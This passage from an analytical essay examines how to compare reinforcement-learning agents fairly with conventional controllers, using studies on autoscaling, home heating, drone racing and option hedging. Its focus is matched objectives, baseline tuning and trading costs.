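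Zhang and colleagues call the rule "calibrated" because, they say, its 70 per cent target is the default in production. That is doubtful, since the accepted answer to elamin's question in the forum thread *Horizontal Pod Autoscalers (HPA), what's the default CPU usage?* gives the default as 80 per cent. More importantly, a default is not a tuned setting, and they report no other targets. They did calibrate the simulator, adjusting it so that the rule adds a copy at about 100 requests per minute per copy.

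Their formulas suggest that another target would have done better on constant traffic. At 100 requests a minute, a single copy runs at 75 per cent load and returns 95 per cent of its responses within 130 milliseconds, well under the 500-millisecond limit. A 70 per cent target requires a second copy at that load, which an 80 per cent target would avoid. The rule had already won on constant traffic, and it could probably have done so at considerably lower cost.

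On bursty traffic, a lower target might reduce violations instead, because the rule would keep more copies running for the same load. The target trades cost against service, much like the weights in a reward. *ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) ran the rule at targets of 50 and 80 per cent on a small real cluster that hosted a demonstration online shop. For each target, it measured the number of copies and the share of requests that took longer than 500 milliseconds.

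This allows a fairer test of PPO. Ignoring rounding, the formula that Zhang and colleagues use for processor load implies that a target of about 57 per cent would make the rule use 24 per cent more copies, the same capacity as PPO. If the rule still had more than 13.7 violations at that setting, PPO would be adding copies at better moments. If it had fewer, the extra capacity alone would explain PPO's advantage.

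### Heating a house at unequal comfort

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested an agent and a predictive controller for about a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Each hour, both methods chose a thermostat setting for the heat pump, using the same kind of thermal model and 24-hour weather forecasts. After adjustment for outdoor temperature, the agent cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9 per cent compared with ordinary operation, and the predictive controller cut it by 18.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, about 3 to 38 per cent for the agent and 4 to 31 per cent for the controller. The difference between the two methods was not significant in a direct test (p = 0.80).

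Both methods used the same form of objective, with prices on energy, peak power and each degree-hour away from the occupants' preferred temperature, but they set the price of discomfort differently. Twice a day, the predictive controller searched for the lowest price that would keep the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10 per cent, then raised it slightly for the day and cut it sharply for the night. The agent used a fixed $3 per degree-hour, which the researchers had set by hand after simulations.

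The house averaged 18.3 °C under the agent and 19.1 °C under the predictive controller, while the occupants' preferred temperature averaged 19.5 °C. The estimated share of dissatisfied people was 13.5 per cent with the agent and 9.9 per cent with the controller. The occupants reported discomfort three times during the agent's month. Two of those reports came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had said they preferred at that time, so tracking the preferred temperature perfectly would not have guaranteed comfort.

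Mulayim and colleagues' second adjustment comes closer to a comparison at equal comfort. It relates energy use to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so that keeping the house cooler no longer counts as a saving. The agent's saving fell to 8.0 per cent and the predictive controller's to 11.3 per cent, which put the controller ahead, though this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.25). According to the fitted lines, the agent would use about 3.6 per cent more energy than the controller to maintain the same temperature difference. By the same fit, the agent would have used about 3.7 kWh more a day to keep the house 0.8 °C warmer, as the controller did.

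This adjustment equalises average temperature, but comfort also depends on when the house is warm. A proper test would have raised the agent's penalty for discomfort until its estimated dissatisfaction matched the controller's, then alternated the two methods within one winter. In the actual trial, the controller's data came from early 2023 and the agent's from early 2025, and the agent was still adapting when its month ended.

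A homeowner might care more about installation. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up the agent in another house would take six engineer-days, compared with nine for the predictive controller. One engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, or several years of energy savings in a typical home. If that estimate holds, the three days saved matter far more to the system claim than a difference of 2.8 percentage points in energy.

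### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Indiana trial and other comparisons of these methods each used only one treatment of comfort per method, so any measured gap reflects both the algorithm and how its designers expressed comfort. To separate the two effects, they gave a predictive controller and two learning algorithms the same objective to minimize: energy use plus a weight w times the number of degrees outside the comfort limits. They tested twelve values of w, from 0.02 to 2, in a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels. They retuned the training settings for each learning algorithm at each weight, using 128 trials each time.

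The three curves of energy against discomfort lie close together. At the largest weight, the methods' energy use differed by at most 2 per cent. Replacing the weighted penalty with a strict comfort constraint changed energy use by 7 to 33 per cent. Researchers who gave one method a penalty and the other a constraint could easily mistake that difference for an effect of learning.

Even equal weights did not guarantee equal comfort. The three methods reached similar combinations of energy and discomfort, but at somewhat different values of w, so comparing them at a single weight could show a gap between methods whose curves nearly coincide. This risk is greatest when comfort is already good, because a small difference in comfort can then mean a large difference in energy. As w rises beyond about 0.4, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grows about a hundredfold.

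The study covers one simulated house, and the methods did not have equal information. The predictive controller received exact forecasts for the next 24 hours, including the heat given off by people and appliances. The agents saw weather forecasts for only a few moments in the next 12 hours and had no forecast of that indoor heat. The curves were still close, so in this house the designer's choice of weight affected the energy bill more than the choice of algorithm did. Designers seldom scrutinize the weight closely. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 reinforcement-learning studies that found 68 different reward structures, with weights chosen by trial.

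## Whether a better objective counts as an unfair advantage

Each of those four procedures removes differences in objectives or holds them constant. But a conventional method may be unable to optimize the objective the agent was trained on. Matching objectives would then mean giving both methods one that neither users nor researchers want, and the test would leave out the agent's ability to optimize a better one, which may be the main benefit of learning.

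### The argument for matching and the objection to it

The argument for matching has five premises:

1. Optimising a method for a quantity tends to improve its score on that quantity.
2. The evaluation metric often lies closer to one side's objective than to the other's.
3. A gap in the score can therefore come from the difference in objectives, from how well each method pursues its own objective, or from both.
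4. The method claim concerns only how well each method finds decisions for a given objective.
5. The conventional method could have pursued the agent's objective if someone had set it up to do so.

If all five hold, an evaluator has to match the objectives before attributing the gap to learning. They clearly hold for the lunch boxes, where the shop could adopt the agent's goal by changing one line in a spreadsheet.

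The objection is that the last premise is false. A predictive controller usually improves its plan by calculating how the cost changes with each small change in the controls, so it needs a smooth cost. It also has to finish within hundredths of a second, so it can look only a short way ahead. Engineers whose real goal does not fit these limits substitute one that does, such as following a path they planned earlier. Reinforcement learning needs only a number after each step, and that number can change abruptly. If an evaluator makes the agent follow the path too, learning may show no benefit, even if an agent free to pursue the real goal would have achieved it better.

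This objection also challenges the fourth premise, because on this view the range of objectives a method can optimise is part of the method. An agent could win because it finds better decisions for the same objective, or because it can optimise a better objective. Testing each explanation requires a different experiment, and one study of drone racing ran both.

### An agent and two controllers on a race track

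In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared a reinforcement-learning agent with two kinds of predictive control on a drone-racing track with seven gates. Two of the gates are stacked, so the drone has to fly through the upper one and immediately dive through the lower. The aim is to finish as fast as possible, but calculating the fastest possible flight takes hours. No controller can repeat that calculation in the air, so all three methods optimize a substitute objective.

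Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest flight in advance, which gives a planned position and speed for every moment. During the flight, a predictive controller minimises the squared deviations from this plan. Contouring control follows a path that has no preset timing. It maximises progress along the path minus a penalty for straying from it, so the controller sets the speed during the flight.

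The agent has no path. Its reward at step k is

$$r_k = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1}\rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k\rVert - 0.01\,\lVert \omega_k\rVert$$

where g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate. A collision costs 10 points and finishing the race earns 10. Song and colleagues call this objective gate progress.

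Rewarding gate progress encourages short lap times only indirectly. When the rewards are summed over several steps, the intermediate distances cancel, much as shaping terms do, so the drone receives about the same total for reaching a gate however long it takes. Flying faster increases the discounted return mainly because later rewards count for less. Song and colleagues accordingly describe all three objectives as proxies for finishing in the shortest time.

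They tested each method from 50 random starting positions in two simulators. The nominal simulator uses the simple physics with which they designed all three methods, while the realistic one models the airflow around the propellers in detail. They then flew a real drone. The table gives average lap times and success rates:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
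| Nominal simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no lap time, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real flight | no lap time, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The agent was the slowest of the three in the nominal simulator. Its advantage was reliability, which mattered more as the physics diverged from the model. In real flight it was also 0.19 seconds faster than contouring control, but the methods' lap times had standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, so the difference in success rates is more striking.

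Trajectory tracking failed because the fastest flight uses all the thrust, leaving none to correct errors. If the drone falls behind schedule, the controller also steers toward a point farther ahead and may cut a corner into a gate. The real drone crashed immediately after launch.

### Separating the method from the objective

To test the optimisation method, Song and colleagues trained an agent to follow the same fastest trajectory as the predictive controller, with the same quadratic cost and weights. The agent had a larger average tracking cost in both simulators. It still matched the controller's lap time of 4.9 seconds in the nominal simulator, and both performed badly in the realistic one. When both had the same objective, learning found slightly worse decisions than the conventional method, as it did in the lunch-box example.

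To test the effect of the objective, Song and colleagues used one learning algorithm to train two agents, one on trajectory tracking and the other on gate progress. Both flew well in the nominal simulator. In the realistic simulator, the tracking agent failed, while the gate-progress agent passed every gate and kept its lap times low. It had learned to fly nearer the centres of the gates, which left more room for error. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning wins because it "optimizes a better objective", not because it optimises a given objective better.

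The second experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The tracking agent followed the most fragile trajectory available, which left no thrust in reserve. Earlier researchers had planned a trajectory with a lower thrust limit, and their controller completed all its real flights with an average lap time of 6.12 seconds. Tracking can therefore be robust if the plan is slower. The experiment also measured the objective's effect only on an agent. As with the forecast and the safety margin in the lunch-box table, the effect of one change may depend on the other, so gate progress might help a conventional optimiser more or less than it helped the agent.

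### Giving the agent's goal to a conventional optimiser

Measuring that effect requires a conventional optimiser that maximises gate progress, a combination the study did not test. Song and colleagues left it out because they believe the objective "cannot be optimized with classic optimal control methods". They say it is nonlinear and nonconvex, which means a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. But they also say the drone's physics already makes the other two control problems nonconvex. A more specific obstacle is that the target changes suddenly when the drone passes a gate, which gradient-based solvers handle badly.

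Some optimisers do not need gradients. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) used one called model predictive path integral control. At each step it makes 8,192 random variations on its current plan and simulates the next 0.6 seconds of flight under each. It then averages the plans, giving far more weight to those with low costs. The cost function can therefore be discontinuous.

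Their version of gate progress uses squared distances. Between gates, the intermediate terms cancel, so the controller minimizes the drone's distance to the current gate 0.6 seconds from now. They had to add a rule for when to switch gates and a penalty that keeps the drone from veering towards the next gate before it has passed the current one. The controller's objective is therefore similar to the agent's but not identical. The agent also learns to account for rewards well beyond 0.6 seconds, so the two objectives would differ slightly even if they used the same formula.

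Using one model of the drone, Zhao and colleagues compared gate progress with contouring control under both the sampling method and a gradient-based solver. These are the simulated times for three laps, in seconds:

| Track | Planned fastest flight | Contouring, gradient-based | Contouring, sampling | Gate progress, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 7.29 | 7.65 | 7.14 | 7.47 |
| Figure of eight | 10.72 | 12.03 | 10.26 | 11.16 |
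| Stacked gates | 16.52 | 17.10 | 17.43 | 17.16 |

A conventional optimiser can therefore use the same kind of objective as the agent, and it came within 2 to 4 per cent of the planned fastest time. But gate progress was not clearly the better objective. With the sampling method, it beat contouring only on the track with stacked gates. Two of the contouring times are shorter than the planned fastest time, presumably because those flights cut corners, missing the gate centres by an average of 0.37 and 0.49 metres. The times therefore do not compare the two objectives at equal accuracy.

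In real flight on a small circular track, the drone took 6.56 seconds with the gate-progress objective. With the contouring objective, it took 7.13 seconds using sampling and 5.84 using the gradient-based solver. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sampling method's weaker results to the drone's onboard computer, which could handle only 2,048 variations per step. They did not include an agent or report how often each controller survived a change in the physics, the measure on which Song and colleagues found the agent's advantage.

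The same laboratory later added a depth camera so that the controller could find gates that were not in their expected positions. In *Vision-Guided MPPI for Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report perfect success in simulation at up to 10 metres per second with undisturbed gates. A published agent reached a top speed of 5.3 metres per second, but they call this comparison "inherently unfair" because the agent had flown among obstacles. The result shows that the objective works with onboard vision, but not whether planning or learning is the better way to achieve it.

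*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a matched test by training a hybrid and an ordinary agent on the same gate-progress reward. In the hybrid, a neural network sets the cost function that a predictive controller minimises. On the track with stacked gates, the hybrid flew a real drone at an average of 5.40 seconds a lap with 87.5 per cent success, and the ordinary agent averaged 5.39 seconds with 85.7 per cent. In simulation on a different track, with a gust whose force was one and a half times the drone's weight, the hybrid succeeded in 83 per cent of flights and the ordinary agent in 6.5 per cent, although neither had trained with wind.

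With a shared reward, putting a planner inside the agent barely reduced its speed and made it much more robust to wind. But training the hybrid took 11.5 hours instead of 21 minutes, and because it is still a learned method, it cannot replace the conventional optimiser missing from the original study.

### Varied training and the tuning of the baselines

The agent had another advantage, domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated physics during training so that the agent learns to cope with a range of drones. Song and colleagues varied the drag and how much thrust each command produced, both in training and when they tested all three methods in the nominal simulator. The agent had therefore trained on the kind of disturbance used in the test, while the controllers planned with fixed values.

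Randomisation may explain part of the success in real flight, but it does not explain the second separating experiment, because neither agent was trained with it. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a similar gate-progress reward for two sizes of racing drone, varying the physical parameters by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. Agents trained on this reward without variation scored highest in simulation but soon went off course in reality. On the smaller drone, they passed 5 to 7 gates in twelve seconds, compared with 38 or 39 for agents trained with 10 per cent variation.

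Variation may be less necessary on Song and colleagues' drone because their agent sends thrust and rotation commands to a fast low-level controller, which can correct some errors. Ferede and colleagues' agents command the motors directly.

Ferede and colleagues also show that gate progress can be improved on. For the larger drone, they calculated an optimal lap of 1.07 seconds, while their fastest agents took 1.6 seconds in simulation. An optimal lap forced through the centre of every gate took 1.53 seconds. Most of the agents' lost time therefore came from staying near the centres, which the reward encourages and a race does not require. A direct reward does not guarantee that an agent will beat conventional control either. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes earlier agents for real racing cars that failed to match predictive control.

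The baselines' tuning matters just as much. Contouring control has weights that trade speed against accuracy, and an expert has to adjust them at the track. In earlier work, researchers accepted an average lap of 5.8 seconds to make real flights robust. That setting and the 6.12-second tracking controller are closer to what a careful practitioner would fly than the versions that crashed in half or all of their flights. The agent is 0.45 to 0.77 seconds faster than these two but crashes in 15 per cent of flights. It is both faster and more reliable than the 5.54-second contouring controller, so its lead over hand-tuned contouring does not depend entirely on how the tuner set the trade-off.

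Tuning is another way to make a conventional method pursue the real goal. The contouring objective does not directly include lap time, as *Contextual Tuning of Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2021) notes for cars, but an automatic search can choose the weights that produce the fastest laps. Krinner, Romero and colleagues ran such a search over 600 simulated flights of three laps each in *MPCC++* (2024). They also confined the drone to a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate, and in one version they corrected the controller's model with data from real flights on the same track.

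In real flight on the track with stacked gates, the improved controller averaged 5.41 seconds a lap without the corrected model and 5.38 with it, and both versions completed every flight. Krinner and colleagues list Song and colleagues' figures for the agent, 5.35 seconds and 85 per cent success, so they apparently did not fly it again. Ordinary contouring control, tuned by the same search, averaged 5.67 seconds and succeeded 59.3 per cent of the time. Better tuning alone therefore left the controller slower and less reliable than the agent, but adding the tunnel almost removed the difference in speed and may have made the controller more reliable.

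The 100 per cent success rate is less certain than it looks. Krinner and colleagues describe ten test flights, and a controller that succeeds 85 per cent of the time would still complete ten in a row about one time in five. A rate of 59.3 per cent cannot come from ten flights, so they may have counted laps. Thirty successful laps in a row would be much stronger evidence, though laps within one flight are not independent. Krinner and colleagues also say the new controller took considerable engineering effort, and nobody made a similar effort to improve the 2023 agent.

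### Which claim each comparison supports

No single combination of method and objective supports a claim by itself. The evidence comes from comparing them:

| Comparison | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and predictive controller, both tracking the fastest trajectory | The controller tracks more accurately | Evidence against the method claim for this goal |
| Two agents, one tracking and one pursuing gate progress | Gate progress is more robust | The objective matters for this learning algorithm |
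| Gate-progress agent and controllers with their usual goals | The agent is more reliable, and faster in real flight | The system claim against the 2023 controllers, but not clearly against the improved one |
| Agent and conventional optimiser, both pursuing gate progress | Nobody has run a matched test in these studies | The method claim for this goal remains open |

For the system claim, a better objective is a fair advantage. A racing team wants fast, complete laps and has no reason to care whether they come from a better goal or a better search. But the team needs to compare the agent with a conventional system tuned for the same purpose, and by 2024 that system was about as fast as the agent.

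For the method claim, whether a better objective is an unfair advantage depends on whether the conventional method could have used it too. If it could, as the thermostat could be set to 20 °C, the gain comes from the objective, and matching correctly removes it. If it could not, the ability to use the objective is a real benefit of learning. This still differs from the claim that learning finds better decisions for a given goal, which Song and colleagues' own experiment contradicts for tracking.

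Later writers do not always distinguish the two. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) cites the 2023 conclusion among its reasons for using reinforcement learning to rescue skidding cars. It also describes an agent that achieved superhuman lap times in the racing game Gran Turismo with a reward for progress along the centreline, which it identifies as the contouring objective. Conventional controllers already used that objective, so the agent's success cannot be due simply to an objective they could not express. It could come from optimising over a longer stretch of track, or from avoiding the approximations that a controller needs to run in real time.

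Whether a conventional method can use an objective also depends on the solver and the computer. The gradient-based solvers of 2023 could not optimise gate progress, but in 2025 a sampling method did so on a drone's own computer. A researcher who wants to exempt an objective from matching therefore needs to show that suitable conventional optimisers, including gradient-free ones, fail on it.

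## Option hedging: when the reward pays for more than the hedge

In drone racing, the agent's reward matched the user's goal better than some conventional objectives did, but in option hedging it can match the goal less well. A bank hedges to remove a risk, but an agent can score well on a common measure of risk by taking on a new one.

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. Suppose a bank sells a call with a strike of $100 on a share that now costs $100. The bank owes the holder $15 if the share ends at $115, and nothing if it ends below $100. The bank keeps the price of the option either way and wants to cover the possible payout without betting on the share.

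The standard method is the hedging formula mentioned earlier, which gives the number of shares that offsets small price moves. That number is the option's delta, the change in its price per dollar of change in the share price. Delta changes with the share price and the time left, so the bank has to keep adjusting its holding. In the Black–Scholes model, ignoring interest and dividends,

$$\Delta = F(d_1), \qquad d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + \sigma^2\tau/2}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}$$

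where F is the standard normal distribution function, S the share price, K the strike, τ the time left in years and σ the volatility, which is the annual standard deviation of the share's returns.

Only σ cannot be observed directly. Traders find the value of σ at which the Black–Scholes price equals the option's market price, and use this implied volatility to calculate delta, which is then called the practitioner Black–Scholes delta. The choice of σ can change delta substantially. For a three-month option with a strike of $110 on a $100 share, delta is 0.18 at a volatility of 20 per cent and 0.29 at 30 per cent.

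### Deep hedging and the worst cases

Deep hedging, introduced under that name in 2019, replaces the formula with a neural network. A program simulates many price paths, and the network sets the holding at each date. The program then calculates the hedging error for each path, the payout owed minus the value of the hedging portfolio, and adjusts the network to reduce a measure of risk over all the errors.

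The bank's trades do not affect the simulated prices, so the program can calculate how each holding changes the final error without trying alternatives. Some researchers therefore deny that deep hedging is reinforcement learning. Godin (2026), in *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?*, argues that it is, because the standard reinforcement-learning textbook includes methods that learn a policy directly from the results of complete episodes.

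A common choice of risk measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathrm{E}\,[\,\xi \mid \xi \ge q_\alpha\,]$$

where ξ is the hedging error and q is the level that the error stays at or below with probability α. CVaR at 95 per cent is thus the average error in the worst 5 per cent of cases. At 50 per cent it covers the worse half, and at 1 per cent it covers everything except the best 1 per cent, so it is almost the ordinary average.

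### Lower measured risk through speculation

François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained agents at eight levels of CVaR to hedge a 63-day call option. The share price and strike were both 100, and the option cost 3.16. They simulated 400,000 paths for training and 100,000 for testing from a model of the S&P 500 with changing volatility, and assumed no trading costs. They calculated delta from the same model, and both the agents and the delta hedge used the current volatility.

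The table compares each agent with the delta hedge. The third column gives the average profit from the difference between the two holdings, and R-squared is the share of the variation in the agent's holding that delta explains.

| CVaR level | Reduction in CVaR | Average profit from the difference | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 1.26 | 1.37 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 1.37 | 0.003 |
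| 85% | 0.13 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.13 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.81 |

CVaR at 1 per cent is almost the average error, so an agent can reduce it simply by making money. The reduction of 1.37 at the top of the table, ten times the reduction at the bottom, is the agent's extra profit.

The simulated share price rose by about 15 per cent a year on average, while borrowing cost 2.66 per cent, so holding more shares was profitable. A borrowing limit let the agent start with about 1.03 shares, roughly twice the delta hedge. All the agents trained at 50 per cent or below earned almost the same extra profit, and their holdings hardly followed delta. They had probably learned to hold about as many shares as the limit allowed.

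A bank could make the same bet by delta hedging and separately buying shares with borrowed money. The bet also has a small chance of a very large loss, to which CVaR at these levels gives little weight. François and colleagues call the difference between the two hedges a statistical arbitrage if it needs no initial investment and is better than doing nothing under the risk measure. The difference meets this definition for the agents trained at 20 per cent and below. It narrowly misses for the agent trained at 50 per cent, but that agent behaves in much the same way.

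At CVaR levels of 85 to 95 per cent, profits in good outcomes no longer offset losses in bad ones, and the agents follow delta closely. They reduce CVaR by 0.12 to 0.13, which is about 4 per cent of the option's price, or 4 to 8 per cent of the delta hedge's own CVaR. This is a more believable estimate of their improvement. But the delta hedge is designed to neutralise small price moves, not to minimise CVaR, so an evaluator would need to compare the agents with a conventional method that minimises the same CVaR before crediting the gain to learning.

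### Separating the hedge from the bet

Under some assumptions, we can write the hedge and the bet as separate terms. Arzel and Lehdili (2026), in *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging*, consider an investor who has sold a call, pays no trading costs and has an exponential utility function with risk aversion γ. The best number of shares to hold is

$$y^* = \Delta + \frac{\mu - r}{\sigma^2\,\gamma\,S\,e^{r\tau}}$$

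where μ is the share's expected annual return and r is the interest rate. The second term does not depend on the option at all, and the investor would hold those shares without having sold one. Suppose the share costs $100, its volatility is 20 per cent and its expected return is 5 percentage points above the interest rate. Ignoring the small interest factor, the extra holding is about an eighth of a share if γ is 0.1, but 1.25 shares if γ is 0.01, more than twice a typical delta of 0.52. Only for a very risk-averse investor does the bet disappear.

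In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) derive a similar split for learned hedges and propose removing the bet by reweighting the simulated paths before training, so that no trading strategy profits on average after costs. They tested this on an option that pays a fixed sum if the share ends above the strike. After they subtracted the bet from the ordinary agent's trades, its results closely matched those of the agent trained on reweighted paths.

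They then changed the path probabilities in ways that hurt the ordinary agent. Its results became much worse, while the other agent's barely changed. Because they chose changes unfavourable to the bet, the test shows a weakness but not how often it would matter.

In *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning*, Lucius, Koch and colleagues (2025) go further and leave the option's gain or loss out of the reward. Their agent trades an index fund and is rewarded for trading profit minus costs. They score it by the Sharpe ratio, which is average profit divided by its standard deviation. Delta hedges scored worse, so the paper omits them from its main tables, but a delta hedge is not supposed to make a profit. The comparison tests whether the agent trades profitably, and even on that test the agent's confidence interval overlapped with that of holding the fund.

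### When only the agent accounts for trading costs

Besides profit, a reward can include trading costs, which the delta formula ignores. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) studied such a reward with two hedging instruments. Vega is the sensitivity of an option's price to implied volatility. Shares have no vega, so traders offset it with a second option. A delta-vega hedge holds enough of the second option to cancel the vega, then enough shares to cancel the remaining delta.

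The agent's reward at each step is

$$r = p - \lambda p^2$$

where p is the profit or loss after trading costs and λ sets the aversion to risk. Adding up these rewards approximates a mean-variance objective, which is the average final profit minus λ times its variance. The first term rewards profit, so the agent might again learn to speculate. Colombi and colleagues prevented this by training on risk-neutral paths, which contain no risk premium, the average profit that investors earn for bearing risk. The agent can then improve its objective only by reducing variance or costs.

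They first tested the agent in simulation, with both sides adjusting their holdings five times a day for 60 days. The table gives the trading costs and the objective at λ = 1. Profits and costs are percentages of the initial share price, and a higher objective is better.

| Cost rate, shares / option | Cost paid, delta-vega | Cost paid, agent | Objective, delta-vega | Objective, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
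| 0.01% / 1% | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| 0.01% / 5% | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.87 | −0.51 |
| 0.05% / 5% | 0.84 | 0.35 | −1.07 | −0.56 |

The delta-vega hedge is slightly ahead at the lowest costs, but the agent then takes a lead that grows as costs rise. Colombi and colleagues retrained the agent for each row, while the delta-vega hedge makes the same trades in all three. The hedge's whole decline from −0.23 to −1.07 therefore comes from paying more for trades that a cost-conscious trader would have reduced. Even with retraining, the agent barely changed how much of the option it traded. It already traded about half as much as the delta-vega hedge at the lowest costs, so the gap between their trading costs widened as trading became more expensive.

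Colombi and colleagues state that their benchmarks ignore trading costs, as in most related work. They did not test how much of the agent's lead would remain against a benchmark that took costs into account, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose the delta-vega hedge rebalanced once a day instead of five times. When the target holding moves randomly, total trading grows roughly with the square root of the number of adjustments, so costs in the last row would fall from 0.84 to about 0.38. The variance of the hedging error would rise about fivefold, to around 0.3. The objective would then be about −0.7, compared with −0.56 for the agent.

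By this estimate, the mismatch accounts for about three-quarters of the agent's lead at the highest costs. The rule of thumb is less reliable near expiry, when delta can jump, so a simulation would have to confirm the figure.

*Deep Gamma Hedging* (Armstrong and Tatlow, 2024) found an even larger reversal. An option's gamma is the rate at which its delta changes, and a gamma hedge uses a second option to cancel it. The paper's gamma hedge rebalanced 1,000 times a year regardless of trading costs. With no trading costs, its average error was 0.01 thousandths of the strike price, against 0.57 for the agent. At costs typical of the S&P 500, the gamma hedge's error rose to 2.92 and the agent's to 0.58. At higher costs, the errors were 30.07 and 2.83. A plain delta hedge beat both at the S&P 500 costs, with an error of 0.46, so an evaluator who compared the agent only with the gamma hedge would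 have credited it with a large win.

### Benchmarks that take costs into account

For hedging with shares alone, cost-aware methods have existed for decades. In 1985 Leland proposed using a higher volatility in the delta formula to allow for trading costs. In 1989 Hodges and Neuberger showed that the best policy has a no-trade region, meaning that the bank leaves its holding alone until it drifts too far from delta. Whalley and Wilmott derived a simple approximation for the region in 1997, which Arzel and Lehdili give as

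$$h = \left(\frac{3\,k\,S\,\Gamma^2}{2\gamma}\right)^{1/3}$$

where k is the cost as a fraction of the amount traded, Γ is gamma and γ is again risk aversion. The bank trades only when its holding leaves the band from Δ − h to Δ + h, and then only as far as the nearest edge. For a three-month option with a strike of $100 on a $100 share, a volatility of 20 per cent, a cost of 0.05 per cent and γ of 0.1, delta is 0.52 and the bank can hold anything from 0.41 to 0.63 shares. Because of the cube root, costs have to rise eightfold to double the width of the band.

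Colombi and colleagues point out that extending such results to delta-vega hedging remains a major challenge. But a benchmark with a simple trading rule can still be fairer than one without. In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to an agent and a delta-gamma hedge. Both kept their current holdings unless the proposed changes in shares and options added up to more than a threshold. The researchers tuned the threshold separately for each method, cost level and risk measure.

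The task was to hedge a 63-day straddle, which combines a call and a put (an option to sell) with the same strike, using shares and a longer-dated call. The table gives the mean squared hedging error for agents trained to minimise it:

| Cost of trading the option | Delta-gamma, no threshold | Delta-gamma, threshold | Agent, no threshold | Agent, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
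| 0.5% | 0.837 | 0.711 | 0.124 | 0.122 |
| 1% | 1.092 | 0.821 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| 2% | 1.957 | 1.197 | 0.193 | 0.179 |

Without thresholds, the conventional hedge's error is about six times the agent's when trading is free and ten times at a cost of 2 per cent. With thresholds, the ratio stays between about six and seven at every cost level. The agent's relative advantage therefore grew as costs rose almost entirely because it was compared with a hedge that ignored them. Trading costs cannot explain the remaining sixfold advantage, because it exists even when trading is free.

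Part of the agent's remaining lead probably comes from its objective. It minimises the error at expiry and can correct earlier mistakes, while the delta-gamma hedge only neutralises that day's sensitivities. The agent also holds fewer options early on, which François and colleagues say reduces its losses from the volatility risk premium.

To prevent speculation, they penalised any path on which the shortfall exceeded the initial value of the portfolio. They found almost no correlation between the risk premium and the agent's option holding, and the difference between the two hedges did not qualify as a statistical arbitrage. The correlation test would detect an agent that changed its holding with the premium, but not one that always held fewer options.

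*Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (Kumar, 2026) compared deep hedging with established single-instrument methods on real Bitcoin options. It tested one-day hedges with hourly trading on 16 days between September 2023 and December 2024. The Whalley–Wilmott rule traded about an eighth as often as the ordinary delta hedge and saved an average of $1.79 per option in costs. Three deep-hedging set-ups did worse than every conventional method on every measure, and they traded almost every hour even with a penalty for trading.

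This is weak evidence against learning in general. The agents trained on data from only 37 days, and the test covered a single period dominated by a rising market. Their inputs also left out their current holding, which a no-trade rule needs. One network could have inferred it from its memory of earlier steps, but another received only the last four hours of market data. The Whalley–Wilmott rule always had the current holding as an input, which gave it an information advantage.

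### What each side knows about volatility

Hedging studies also differ in the volatility information they give the agent and the benchmark. In the delta-vega simulations, the benchmark used the true current variance, which no trader can observe. The agent saw only the share price, the two option prices, its holdings and the time to each expiry. It could infer volatility from the option prices, and with no trading costs it closely reproduced the benchmark's hedge. According to Colombi and colleagues, an earlier study gave its agent the true variance during training and had to substitute the VIX, an index of expected volatility, on real data.

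Colombi and colleagues then tested their agent on S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022 against the practitioner delta-vega hedge, which uses implied volatilities. Their trading costs were almost the same, at 0.059 and 0.060 per cent of the initial index level, so the cost mismatch explains little of the result. The standard deviation of profit was 0.48 for the agent and 0.56 for the practitioner hedge. The mean-variance objective, now with λ = 0.5, was −0.07 for the agent and −0.20 for the hedge.

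About 70 per cent of that lead in the objective comes from a higher average profit. The agent was not trained to seek profit, and Colombi and colleagues say the average profits are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their 1,193 test episodes come from only 15 independent periods. The reduction in risk came mostly from 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile. The agent's profits varied more than the practitioner hedge's in 2021 and 2022.

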